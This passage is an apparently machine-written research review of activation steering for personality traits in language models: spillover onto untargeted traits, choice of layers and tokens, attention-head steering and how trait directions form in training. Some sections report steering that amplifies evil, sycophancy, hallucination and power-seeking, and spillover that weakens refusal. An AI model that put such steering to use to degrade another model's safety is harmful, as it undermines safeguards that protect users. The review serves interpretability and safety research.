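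They studied larger models than most studies do, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, and gave them system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes or to dismiss a user's feelings. Steering raised honesty in the Llama model to between 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method, and compassion to between 71 and 78. They also ran longer conversations in which a second copy of the model played the user. The honesty conversations lasted five turns, and in each turn the user asked about a different aspect of one concealed failure. The compassion conversations lasted ten turns.

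Fixed steering of every token held up poorly over these conversations, because the model repeated itself heavily both within its replies and from one reply to the next. Two selective methods repeated far less and still maintained the trait. Both leave a token alone if its activation is already on the right side of a boundary between the trait and its opposite. The first moves any other token to a fixed target value. The second reflects it across the boundary, and with the boundary at m, a token whose reading is r gets the new reading:

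r′ = r + 2α(m − r)

With m = 2 and α = 1, a reading of 0 becomes 4, a reading of 1.8 becomes 2.2, and a reading of 3 does not change, so the tokens with the lowest readings change the most.

An operator can therefore keep steering available for the whole conversation without steering every token. Another option is to repeat prefix steering at the last prompt token of every turn, which would renew its effect each time the user writes, but neither Herbster and colleagues nor Zhu and Zhu tested this.

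### How does a brief push last?

Zhu and Zhu leave this open. The effect could last either in the model's internal state through the KV cache, or only through the words already written.

Their own examples support different answers. Once a model has written "Sorry", that text alone could make it continue refusing. A plain-text answer after long reasoning is harder to explain this way, because the reasoning need not contain any hint about the format of the last line. But the steering could have made the model write its mathematics more plainly from the start, and the last line could have kept that style.

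Heyman and Vandeputte subtracted measurements taken with and without an instruction, using identical words, so the differences could only have come through the internal state. The differences were still large at some tokens well into the answer, which establishes that written instructions can act through that state. Researchers could test whether steering does the same by repeating the subtraction with one steered prompt token in place of the instruction. If the differences faded within a few tokens while the trait continued, the words of the answer must be sustaining the trait.

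The reverse test would steer the last prompt token, replace the model's opening words with ones written by the unsteered model, and let the steered model continue from there. If the trait returned, the cache would be carrying it. This is plausible because Loos and Eberle transferred sycophancy through cached keys and values, but their cache came from a fine-tuned model and covered the answer as well as the prompt.

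Whether the words or the cache carry the trait matters in practice because software doesn't always keep the cache. When a user resumes an old conversation, the system may rebuild the cache by rereading the saved text without steering. A trait carried only by the cache would then disappear partway through the conversation.

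## Which choices protect the traits that were not targeted?

There is little evidence that any choice of layer or tokens reliably protects a model's untargeted traits. Steering one behaviour usually shifts many others, even at strengths that keep the text fluent. In the most detailed comparison of layers, these side effects were largest at a depth where steering also tended to work best. Choosing a layer that disturbs other traits less may therefore also give less control over the targeted trait.

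### How one push moves several traits

Steering vectors for different traits often overlap. Suppose the vectors for warmth and sycophancy each have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.4. Adding 5 units of the warmth vector also moves the activation 5 × 0.4 = 2 units in the sycophancy direction.

The operator can remove the overlap by subtracting 0.4 times the sycophancy vector from the warmth vector, which gives (0.84, −0.37). Adding this vector at strength 5 moves the activation 4.2 units towards warmth and none towards sycophancy. To move it 5 units towards warmth, the operator has to raise the strength to 5.95, which makes the push about 5.5 units long, 9% longer than the original. If the cosine between the two vectors were 0.68, the push would have to be 36% longer.

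Steering one trait can also change another when the cosine between their vectors is zero, because later layers transform the push. Suppose the warmth vector is (1, 0), the sycophancy vector is (0, 1), and later layers add half of the first entry to the second. A warmth push of (4, 0) becomes (4, 2), which raises sycophancy by 2, but a sycophancy push of (0, 4) stays the same and leaves warmth unchanged.

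Traits are also linked through the wording of the answer. A model steered to write briefly has less room for examples and encouragement, so a judge may also rate it as less helpful.

### How much do other behaviours move?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured spillover among 67 behaviours, from conciseness and empathy to spotting harmful intent. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at one layer each, a little before the middle layer, and added the steering vector at every token. For each steered behaviour, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

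Steering one behaviour significantly changed 33% of the others in Gemma-3-4B and about 50% in the two other models. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 in a small control test. A fluency check would have missed these shifts, because Ong and colleagues used only strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20%.

Much of the spillover followed one pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. This pattern explained about 64% of the variation in effects. Answer length itself accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

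Cosine similarity between vectors predicted these effects poorly. It explained at most 19% of the variation on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Some pairs affected each other in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector also did not predict its effect on refusal, so low similarity does not show that a vector is safe.

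A better forecast imitates the downstream links. Ong and colleagues used unsteered text to fit a linear map W from the steered layer to a later one, and a classifier direction r for each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted effect of a steering vector v is then:

predicted effect = (Wv) · r

This method got the direction right for 68 to 78% of the largest effects it predicted, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mainly on the affected behaviour. Some behaviours change easily whichever trait the operator steers, so they are worth monitoring every time.

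The judge's scores may be unreliable. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, and these ratings matched the judge's ranking closely enough to pass a preset test for only four of the behaviours. A second judge model agreed well with the first, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

Spillover can also affect safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports 990 changes in untargeted behaviours across three models and five steering methods. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84% of the total squared change. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) finds signs that persona vectors partly overlap with refusal. In its tests, this overlap mostly improved safety, except when a Llama model was steered against sycophancy.

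Some spillover may be part of what the targeted trait means. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), steering towards agreeableness strengthened a model's prosocial and conflict-management abilities. Steering towards openness improved adaptability and persuasion but weakened performance on structured tasks such as managing responsibilities. These patterns resemble findings about human personality. An operator who wants an open-minded model may be unable to avoid all of these side effects, and may want to keep some.

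### Do the Big Five traits share a small subspace?

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* offers evidence that personality traits overlap heavily. It applies principal component analysis to five vectors, one for each Big Five trait. Three components accounted for 96.3% of the variance among the vectors in Llama-3-8B, 96.4% in Ministral-8B, 95.9% in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 93.4% in Qwen2.5-14B.

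These figures are high partly because the analysis includes only five vectors. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, which leaves at most four dimensions. Five perpendicular vectors of equal length would spread their variance evenly over those four, so three components would account for 75% of it even with no overlap. The reported figures are clearly higher, so the vectors do overlap. But a sixth trait could add another dimension, so the figures don't show that personality in general occupies only three.

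The individual cosines are more useful to an operator. Extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, agreeableness and neuroticism −0.55, and extraversion and conscientiousness only 0.04. Steering towards extraversion should therefore affect openness much more than conscientiousness. This is a prediction, because the paper doesn't report how steering one trait changed the other four.

Making all five vectors perpendicular substantially weakened control, so Ong and colleagues remove the overlap only between pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that steering needs the shared part of the vectors because it helps the model write coherently in character. They also cite earlier work in which perpendicular vectors still interfered with each other, as one would expect from the downstream links.

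### Does spillover depend on the layer?

Raj tested this directly, separately from the protocol for choosing a setting under a damage budget. The test steered one of seven behaviours and measured the change in the probability of the answer matching another behaviour. It covered all 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in each of four models, for 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always a fifth as long as a typical activation at that layer, so differences between layers don't come from differences in relative strength.

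Vector overlap weakly predicted the direction of spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine and effect. This is unlikely to be chance, because none of the other 5,039 ways of relabelling the seven behaviours gave as strong a correlation. Overlap barely predicted the size of the effect (correlation 0.04), so a pair of behaviours with nearly perpendicular vectors could affect each other as much as a pair with similar ones.

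Depth mattered much more for the size of the change in the untargeted behaviour. The average change was about 0.036 when steering 42% of the way up the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths, which ranged from 25% to 75%.

That may not be a reason to avoid the layer at 42%, because in the three models with 32 layers, Raj's separate search picked it as best for 15 of 21 combinations of model and behaviour. A layer where steering has a large effect on the target may also have a large effect on everything else. The useful comparison is the ratio of the effect on the target to the effect on other behaviours. Suppose steering at one layer moves the target by 0.18 and other behaviours by 0.036, while steering at another moves the target by 0.03 and the others by 0.01. The first layer has more spillover but a better ratio, 5 to 1 against 3 to 1. This ratio remains unknown because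 the published spillover figures don't come with target gains at the same strength and depth.

One hint of a better trade-off is that the best layer for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 was 52% of the way up the model, near a depth where average spillover was less than half its peak. That average combines four models and all the behaviours, so it may not hold for that model and trait. Averaging is a particular concern for Qwen2.5, which steered best at 63 to 70%, where its own spillover could peak without showing in the average. All the measurements come from two-choice questions, so they may not carry over to free text.

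### Steering several traits at once

An operator who wants a model to be both warm and candid could steer both traits, which would at least keep either from drifting unnoticed. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at strength 2.5, and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone.

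Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points out of 100. All 40 of these failures involved two traits that the model rarely showed without steering. The high steering strength may explain some of them, since steering strongly toward two traits at one layer can damage the text itself. Zeng and colleagues scored only the two steered traits in each pair, so their results don't show whether the other 17 changed.

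Separate layers might reduce this interference. *SYNC* compares three ways of steering a group of traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One averages the vectors and adds the result at a single layer. Another adds each vector at its own fixed layer. The third, SYNC itself, chooses the layers while the model writes:

1. While the model reads the prompt, add the average of the vectors at every layer.
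2. At each step of the answer, compute the cosine between the activation and each trait's vector at every layer, averaged over the last 32 tokens.
3. Subtract that trait's usual cosine at that layer, then compare the result with the other traits' results.
4. Give each trait the layer where it stands out most, with no two traits sharing a layer, and add its vector there at the next token.

The test used seven traits in two groups. One group had four traits linked to AI risk, such as power-seeking, and the other had evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The table shows how much a trait's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose per unit of steering strength, averaged over all seven.

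| Model and vectors | Merged at one layer | Separate fixed layers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference in means | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Llama, trained vectors | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, difference in means | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, trained vectors | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

Separate layers beat merging in three of the four rows, but the comparison is uneven because averaging four vectors applies each one at only a quarter of its strength, while separate layers apply each in full. The fixed layers were also sometimes poor choices. In Mistral, the search put three of the four AI-risk traits in the bottom three layers, where steering usually does little.

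SYNC's advantage comes mostly from its first step, which steers the prompt at every layer. When *SYNC* combined that step with fixed layers during the answer, most of the gain remained. Choosing layers during the answer added a statistically significant gain in only one combination of model and vectors. Steering the prompt at every layer also adds a lot to the total steering strength, so these results are weak evidence for moving vectors between layers.

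The experiment also doesn't show that SYNC protects other traits. The paper scores answers for traits that the prompt wasn't meant to elicit, but those traits were also being steered, and it counts a rise in them as success. In one example, a question designed to bring out evil also produced an invented criminal organisation. That is the intended result when hallucination is also a target, but an operator who wanted only evil would consider it spillover. The experiment didn't measure fluency or any unsteered traits.

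*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* addresses interference between trait vectors by fitting them in sequence. It trains a classifier for the first trait and uses the classifier's direction as the steering vector. It then trains the second classifier on a mix of normal activations and activations already steered by the first vector at random strengths, so that the second vector works whether or not the first is active. It fits each later vector the same way to account for all the earlier ones. It applies each vector at the layer where high and low examples of that trait separate best.

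The main test tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness in Llama-3-8B. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 5.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Fitted in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
| Fitted independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Sequential method, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

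Sequentially fitted vectors gave much more control than independently fitted ones, with about half the perplexity. The choice of layers also mattered. With random layers (last row), perplexity rose just as much, but extraversion fell and neuroticism hardly changed.

The experiment did not target openness or conscientiousness, so it is one of the few tests of untargeted traits. The paper plots both traits on radar charts and reports minimal interference, but gives no scores for them. Sequential fitting greatly reduced the cosines between the five vectors, including the one between extraversion and openness. That should reduce direct overlap, but not the links that form in later layers. The answers were self-descriptions of under 15 words, so they may not reflect how the model behaves in longer conversations.

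### The experiment that would fill the gap

Most layer and position studies, including those by Bao and colleagues and by Zhu and Zhu, report little beyond the target behaviour, fluency and test scores. Experiments that measure how the choice of token position affects untargeted traits are hard to find.

Reasoning alone can't show which token positions are safer for the untargeted traits. Steering one token leaves most of the answer unsteered, which might protect those traits. But it usually requires a stronger vector at that token, and any change in the opening words can affect the rest of the answer.

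A useful experiment would steer five traits at each of seven depths and score about 20 others, including refusal. At each depth, researchers would steer the whole prompt, the last prompt token, a five-token prefix, the whole answer or every token, using vectors read at the matching position and trying five strengths for each. With 100 prompts per setting, this would require 87,500 answers per model, fewer than the 128,000 that Ong and colleagues generated.

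For each layer and set of positions, researchers should find the steering strength that raises the target trait by a fixed amount, say 30 points out of 100, while keeping coherence above 80. They would then compare the average change in the other traits. If steering the whole answer moved them by 8 points and steering a prefix moved them by 3, the prefix would be the better choice for that trait. Researchers would also steer with random vectors of the same length to estimate how much of each change is noise, and record answer length to estimate how much comes from the model writing more or less.

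## Where in the network do traits arise, and does steering there do less damage?

In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, most traits enter the residual stream largely at one attention layer. For the same control over a trait, steering with a vector built from three attention heads in that layer usually reduced coherence less than ordinary steering. This advantage disappeared when steering the Llama model to be more harmful. Two larger models had several effective layers instead of one.

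### Reading, steering and removing

"Where a trait arises" can mean three different things, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The trait is readable at a layer | train a simple classifier on the layer's activations | test on prompts that don't name the trait |
| Steering at the layer changes the trait | add a vector there and score the answers | random vectors of the same length, and a coherence score |
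| A component is necessary for the trait | remove it while a prompt calls for the trait | remove other components, and test other abilities |

None of these claims implies the others. A trait that lower layers produce can be clearly represented in a layer near the top, even though steering there does little. Steering can also work at a layer that normally plays no part in the trait, because the layers above respond to whatever is in the residual stream.

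Ju, Shao and colleagues (*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, 2025) measured readability in 11 open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. They told each model to answer questions in an extraverted, agreeable or neurotic way and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the personality and measured how much the activations reduced its uncertainty. The table gives that reduction as a share of the maximum for three equally likely personalities.

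| Layers | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 38% | 52% |
| 4–7 | 80% | 85% |
| 8–11 | 95% | 95% |
| 12–15 | 100% | 98% |
| 16–19 | 100% | 100% |

The shares are correct only if the scores use natural logarithms, which would make the maximum ln 3, or 1.099. Ju and colleagues print a base-2 formula, but their scores settle at almost exactly 1.099 in the upper layers of several models. If they do use natural logarithms, the curve levels off around layer 12 because the classifier's score has almost reached its maximum, and the trait could still be developing in the layers above.

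The classifier may also be detecting the instruction instead of the disposition. Every prompt named the personality, so a classifier would score well at any layer that merely encoded the word "extraverted". Ju and colleagues then changed the models' personalities by pushing activations across the classifiers' boundaries, but they did this at every layer, so the result doesn't show which layers matter.

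The separation appears later with other methods. In *DPN-LE* (2026), MLP activations for high-trait and low-trait text formed distinct clusters only from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the gap widened in later layers. The plots of these clusters show only the largest directions of variation, whereas a classifier can also detect smaller ones, which may explain the difference.

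*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of copies fine-tuned to show one personality trait. On a personality questionnaire, each copy's activations grew less similar to the original model's with depth, with larger drops after layer 16. On mathematics problems, the paper found no significant difference. The decline with depth is weak evidence that traits are located in the upper layers. Fine-tuning can alter every layer, and the changes add up in the residual stream, so the gap would probably widen even if every layer contributed equally.

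### Good readers can be poor steering vectors

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) tested the same directions for both probing and steering in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most in this field. They had the model fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then answer ordinary questions as those characters. They used linear regression to find the direction at each layer that best predicted each trait score.

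The directions separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait well, most clearly in the middle to late layers. Steering with them had uneven effects. When the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten, steering shifted its choices between extraverted and introverted statements. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Steering barely changed the answers to open-ended questions, although Frising and Balcells judged this by inspection rather than with a score.

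The directions computed from the last prompt token separated the adjectives cleanly, but they didn't steer reliably, even though Frising and Balcells added them at that same token. Directions computed from the average over the whole prompt steered best.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is warmth plus formality, and the second is formality alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives warmth exactly, so regression finds the direction (1, −1). The −1 cancels out formality when measuring warmth, but adding this vector to the activation lowers the second entry, which makes the model less formal as well as warmer. A difference in means between warm and cold answers of equal formality would give (1, 0), which changes only warmth. *The Steerable Self* found a similar gap in small Llama models, where directions from trained classifiers did not reliably change behaviour.

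Frising and Balcells also saw no systematic difference when they added the vector at different layers. We can infer little from this about where traits arise, since a vector with almost no effect on free text will have almost no effect at any layer.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, give a rough idea of how often features that track a trait fail to change it when used for steering. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were active much more often in sentences showing one end of a Big Five trait than in matched sentences showing the other. One feature at layer 23 was active in 88% of conscientious sentences and 10% of careless ones. Steering with it had little effect, and the model said it would stay calm and focused at every strength from −5 to 5. Three psychologists reviewed the steered answers for 723 such candidates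 and accepted 138, or 19%, as having a clear effect on the trait.

For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues chose features from layers 6 to 13 of 32, lower than the best layers in most sweeps. The table shows how often, in percent, the steered model picked the high-trait option on a multiple-choice test.

| Trait | Layer | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6 | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
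| Conscientiousness | 7 | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Extraversion | 13 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |

We can't tell from layer sweeps whether the early layers are a bad place to steer or just yield bad vectors. These results suggest that a cleaner vector can have a useful effect at about 40% depth, but steering at layer 6 still achieved very little. Each row is a different trait, so the trend with depth could also reflect how easily each trait can be steered.

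### A sharp turn at one attention layer

Izawa and colleagues give the most detailed account of where traits enter the residual stream. Using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the six personas described earlier, they computed persona vectors from the residual stream and from the output of every attention and MLP sublayer. They then measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different layers.

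The direction of the residual-stream vector changed gradually in the lower layers. It then turned sharply when one attention sublayer added its output, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and barely changed in the layers above.

Suppose the persona vector below that layer is (1, 0) and attention adds a difference of (0, 3). The new vector is (1, 3), whose cosine similarity with the old one is only 0.32. If the layers above add (0.2, 0.1), the vector becomes (1.2, 3.1), and its similarity with (1, 3) is over 0.99. We would expect a sharp turn followed by stability if a single sublayer wrote most of the trait and later layers added little to it.

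The turn could also reflect a general change in how the model processes text at that depth. To check, Izawa and colleagues ran the same comparison on average activations from answers to 1,000 ordinary questions. Those activations also shifted, but at different layers. In Llama, they showed no transition at layer 14. In Qwen, their pattern was somewhat similar to the persona pattern but much weaker, so the control is more convincing for Llama.

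Steering gave a similar result. With a neutral system prompt and α = 2.5, Izawa and colleagues added each sublayer's own vector to that sublayer's output. The trait rose most at attention layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, except for hallucination in Qwen, which rose most at layer 19. Steering the MLP outputs had almost no effect.

### Three heads out of hundreds

Attention layers contain many heads whose outputs add up, so Izawa and colleagues could work out each head's share of the trait. They computed a persona vector for each head, projected it into the residual stream to give a contribution cᵢ, and scored it by the dot product with the vector for the whole attention output:

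sᵢ = cᵢ · v, where v = Σ cᵢ

The scores add up to the squared length of v because the contributions add up to v. For example, heads that contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1) give v = (4, 0) and scores of 12, 4 and 0, which sum to 16. A head whose contribution points against v gets a negative score.

A few heads scored much higher than the rest. In Qwen, these were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20, and in Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each contribution, gave the same ranking. Steering these heads one at a time, at α = 7.5, raised the trait scores, though the head with the largest effect varied by persona.

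Izawa and colleagues describe these heads, which they call Style Modulation Heads, as common to every trait. But they made an exception for hallucination in Qwen, where they steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. Inventing facts may depend on different parts of the model from being funny or passionate.

### What happened when they removed the heads

To test whether the heads were necessary, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen system prompts that called for a trait, then set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero on every token of the prompt and the answer. They removed the heads in layer 20 first, then also removed those in layers 15 and 19, where steering had also raised the trait. The trait score dropped sharply. Removing random heads caused no such drop, and removing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 did almost nothing.

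Coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady throughout. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, also held steady when the heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed, but the paper doesn't claim this for layer 19. In Llama, the same procedure reduced the trait without lowering any of the three measures. The steady coherence scores are better evidence that the procedure did little damage than the steady MMLU scores, because steering can ruin a model's text without changing its MMLU accuracy.

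This is good evidence that a small set of heads is necessary for the trait under these conditions, but weaker evidence that the trait resides in one layer, because the full test removed heads from three layers.

Another possible explanation is that the heads fetch the instruction "be evil" for each new word. In these tests the trait came from a system prompt, and attention is the only way for information in the prompt to reach the answer tokens. Removing heads that fetch the instruction would therefore abolish the trait even if the disposition took shape elsewhere. Steering the heads raised the trait under a neutral prompt, so later layers do respond to the heads' output, but this doesn't show that a model with a built-in trait would need those heads.

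Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic with no system prompt and then removing the same heads. If the model stayed sycophantic, the heads would be passing along instructions rather than producing the trait. Mukherjee and colleagues give some reason to expect that the sycophancy would survive, since they got a 48-layer Qwen model to give bad medical advice by fine-tuning only its last three layers.

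### Does steering the heads do less damage?

Izawa and colleagues compared five steering methods, all at the layer where the attention output had the strongest effect. For each persona, they amplified the trait under a neutral prompt and suppressed it under a prompt that called for it, giving 12 conditions per model. They rated each method by its coherence-constrained score, the average of the best trait scores available at coherence levels of 80 and above. The table shows three of the amplification conditions.

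| Source of the vector | Humour, Qwen | "Loser", Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three high-scoring heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Those heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of the 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Steering the residual stream after the MLP, the usual place to steer, generally scored worst. Adding the heads that point against the trait didn't help, although Izawa and colleagues had thought those heads might protect coherence.

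The three exceptions in Llama were making the model more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucination. In these cases, steering the residual stream after attention worked best and steering the heads came second. The gap was large for hallucination, 56.3 against 38.5. Most operators would want to suppress these traits instead, and steering the heads worked best for that in Llama.

Tests of ability gave similar results. Steering the heads preserved MMLU and IFEval scores best for suppression, but steering the residual stream sometimes preserved them better for amplifying harmful traits. Izawa and colleagues limit this reversal to harmful traits in their main text, but describe it for amplification in general in the captions to their full results. An operator who wants to add warmth should therefore test ability separately rather than rely on the coherence result.

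### A better place or a better vector?

Izawa and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that the residual stream collects the output of every earlier layer, including information about facts, places and the topic of the text. A difference in means computed from the stream can pick up some of this information even when it is unrelated to the trait, and steering then amplifies it. Vectors from three heads leave most of it out.

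The transformer's update equations narrow this explanation. Steering three heads with their own vectors changes the stream to:

m′ = h + Attention(h) + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

This is the same as adding one fixed vector, c₁ + c₂ + c₃, to the residual stream just after attention. Four of the five methods in the table, all except steering after the MLP, add a fixed vector at that point and differ only in which vector they add. Izawa and colleagues mainly found a cleaner way to build a vector.

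Most of the benefit came from discarding the other heads in the same layer. If the unrelated material had come mostly from earlier layers, a vector from the whole attention output, which leaves those layers out, should have consistently beaten one from the residual stream after attention. But on a second version of the score, which gives lower values and which Izawa and colleagues report for every condition, the attention-output vector did better in 12 of the 24 conditions and worse in the other 12.

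Leaving out the earlier layers when amplifying hallucination in Llama cut the score from 56.3 to 36.3, so those layers evidently helped. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful answers depend on complex circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning about facts and following instructions. If so, a vector built from three style heads would miss part of what produces the trait.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to ordinary steering. For all five methods, Izawa and colleagues used the layer that worked best for attention outputs, rather than searching for each method's best layer. In Llama that was layer 14, although the persona-vector work recommends layer 16 for the residual stream, and for hallucination in Qwen it was layer 19 instead of 16. A better layer for ordinary steering probably wouldn't close the heads' lead for humour in Qwen, 60.7 against 29.6, but it might erase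 some of their narrow leads.

The results of Zhang and colleagues also suggest, though less consistently, that narrower vectors do less damage. They compared single features with ordinary difference-in-means vectors at the same layers. Steering towards neuroticism with the ordinary vector raised the trait score to 92.9%, but only 14% of the answers were valid, because the model repeated that it felt stuck. With the single feature, the score reached 44.1% and 96% of the answers were valid. For agreeableness, however, the ordinary vector moved the trait further in both directions and kept about 99% of the answers valid. Each method was tested at only one strength, so the ordinary vector may simply have been far too strong for neuroticism.

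### Larger models have several such layers

Izawa and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis on two larger models and found no single turning point in either. In Gemma-3-12B, the persona vector turned sharply at several layers, and steering the attention output worked well at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 of 48. Blas and colleagues' best layer for openness in the same model, 26, is in that range. In Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its MLPs), there was no clear turn. Steering worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer differed by trait.

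Both models still had a few heads with a large effect, but the heads' scores were less reliable for finding them. In Qwen3-30B, the scores did not fully predict which heads steered best. This makes the method harder to use in the larger models, where trying every head would also take more compute.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more room and can spread a function over more layers. The two larger models also differ from the smaller ones in design. Gemma-3 normalises activations both before and after each sublayer and mixes two kinds of attention, and Qwen3-30B uses a mixture of experts. With one model of each kind, we can't separate the effects of size and design. Comparing Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which share a basic design, would be a better test.

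In Gemma-3-12B, coherence didn't fall even at the steering strength that produced the trait most strongly. So a trait that arises at many layers isn't necessarily harder to steer without losing coherence.

Where traits arise may depend on the prompt as well as the model. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) counted "persona neurons", individual MLP units linked to personality, for questions on 30 topics. The proportions in the early, middle and late layers varied with the topic. This fits Gadgil and colleagues' finding that the best layer to steer differs between questions. But a unit whose activity tracks personality does not necessarily cause it, as the conscientiousness feature at layer 23 shows.

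### Which tokens carry the trait?

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a sentence their trait features were most active, taking the three tokens with the highest activation in each sentence. Each example described a situation and then a reaction to it, such as offering comfort after a friend's break-up.

The conscientiousness feature was active almost entirely at full stops, which made up 86% of its top tokens. The other features combined trait words with connecting words and punctuation:

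| Trait | Frequent top tokens |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | "and", "gently", "offer", "empathy" |
| Extraversion | "energy", "and", "enthusiasm", "lively" |
| Neuroticism | "and", "feel", "unable", "overwhelmed" |
| Openness | "and", "unconventional", "norms", "conventional" |

A feature that responds to "gently" or "enthusiasm" may be tracking vocabulary more than a disposition. A full stop has no trait-related meaning of its own, so a feature that is active there must depend on information that attention has gathered from the rest of the sentence. The conscientiousness feature, which is active on full stops, is therefore the best evidence that the model summarizes the trait at sentence boundaries. Heyman and Vandeputte found that written instructions also have their strongest effect at these boundaries.

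These measurements come from sentences the model read, not answers it wrote, and each sentence ended with the clause that showed the trait. The full stop is the first token at which the model can process the whole reaction, so the data would favour it in any case. Zhang and colleagues also didn't try steering only at the tokens where a feature is active. Comparing steering at full stops alone with steering at the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show whether steering has a larger effect at full stops.

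### Trait directions appear early in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that trait directions appear well before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They followed OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. At each of 17 saved checkpoints, they built a persona vector and used it to steer that checkpoint.

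Working steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have emerged even earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining.

The directions kept changing after they first appeared. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, though two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. Most of the change happened early, and consecutive checkpoints always had similar vectors.

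The vectors also changed in what they represented. A judge model labelled the kinds of evil in the text behind each vector, and sadism became more common during training. For sycophancy, the model became less likely to use indirect language to avoid the problem with a user's view. A second model, Apertus-8B, had the same rise in sadism but not the decline in indirectness.

Even the early vectors could steer the finished chat model, though vectors from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. Later training weakened the traits without removing their directions. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced evil and sycophancy the most. In Apertus, evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat model, so early directions don't always last.

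Consistent with this, Ju and colleagues' classifiers detected personality almost as well in most base models as in the chat versions. Sun, Baek and Kim also found that a Llama model given a written personality instruction and a copy fine-tuned for that personality had similar activations at every layer, with cosine similarities above 0.90. Instructions and fine-tuning may therefore both use directions that pretraining had already created.

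These results show when a trait direction forms, but not where in the network. Moskvoretskii and colleagues read and steered each trait at the same layer, either 16 or 20, at every checkpoint, so they could have missed a change during training in the layer where the trait enters the residual stream.

### One place, many places or a path through the answer?

On a localised account, a few components write the trait into the residual stream. On a distributed account, many layers contribute and none is essential. On a trajectory-based account, the words already written and the cached keys and values carry the trait through the answer, so steering early can shape the rest.

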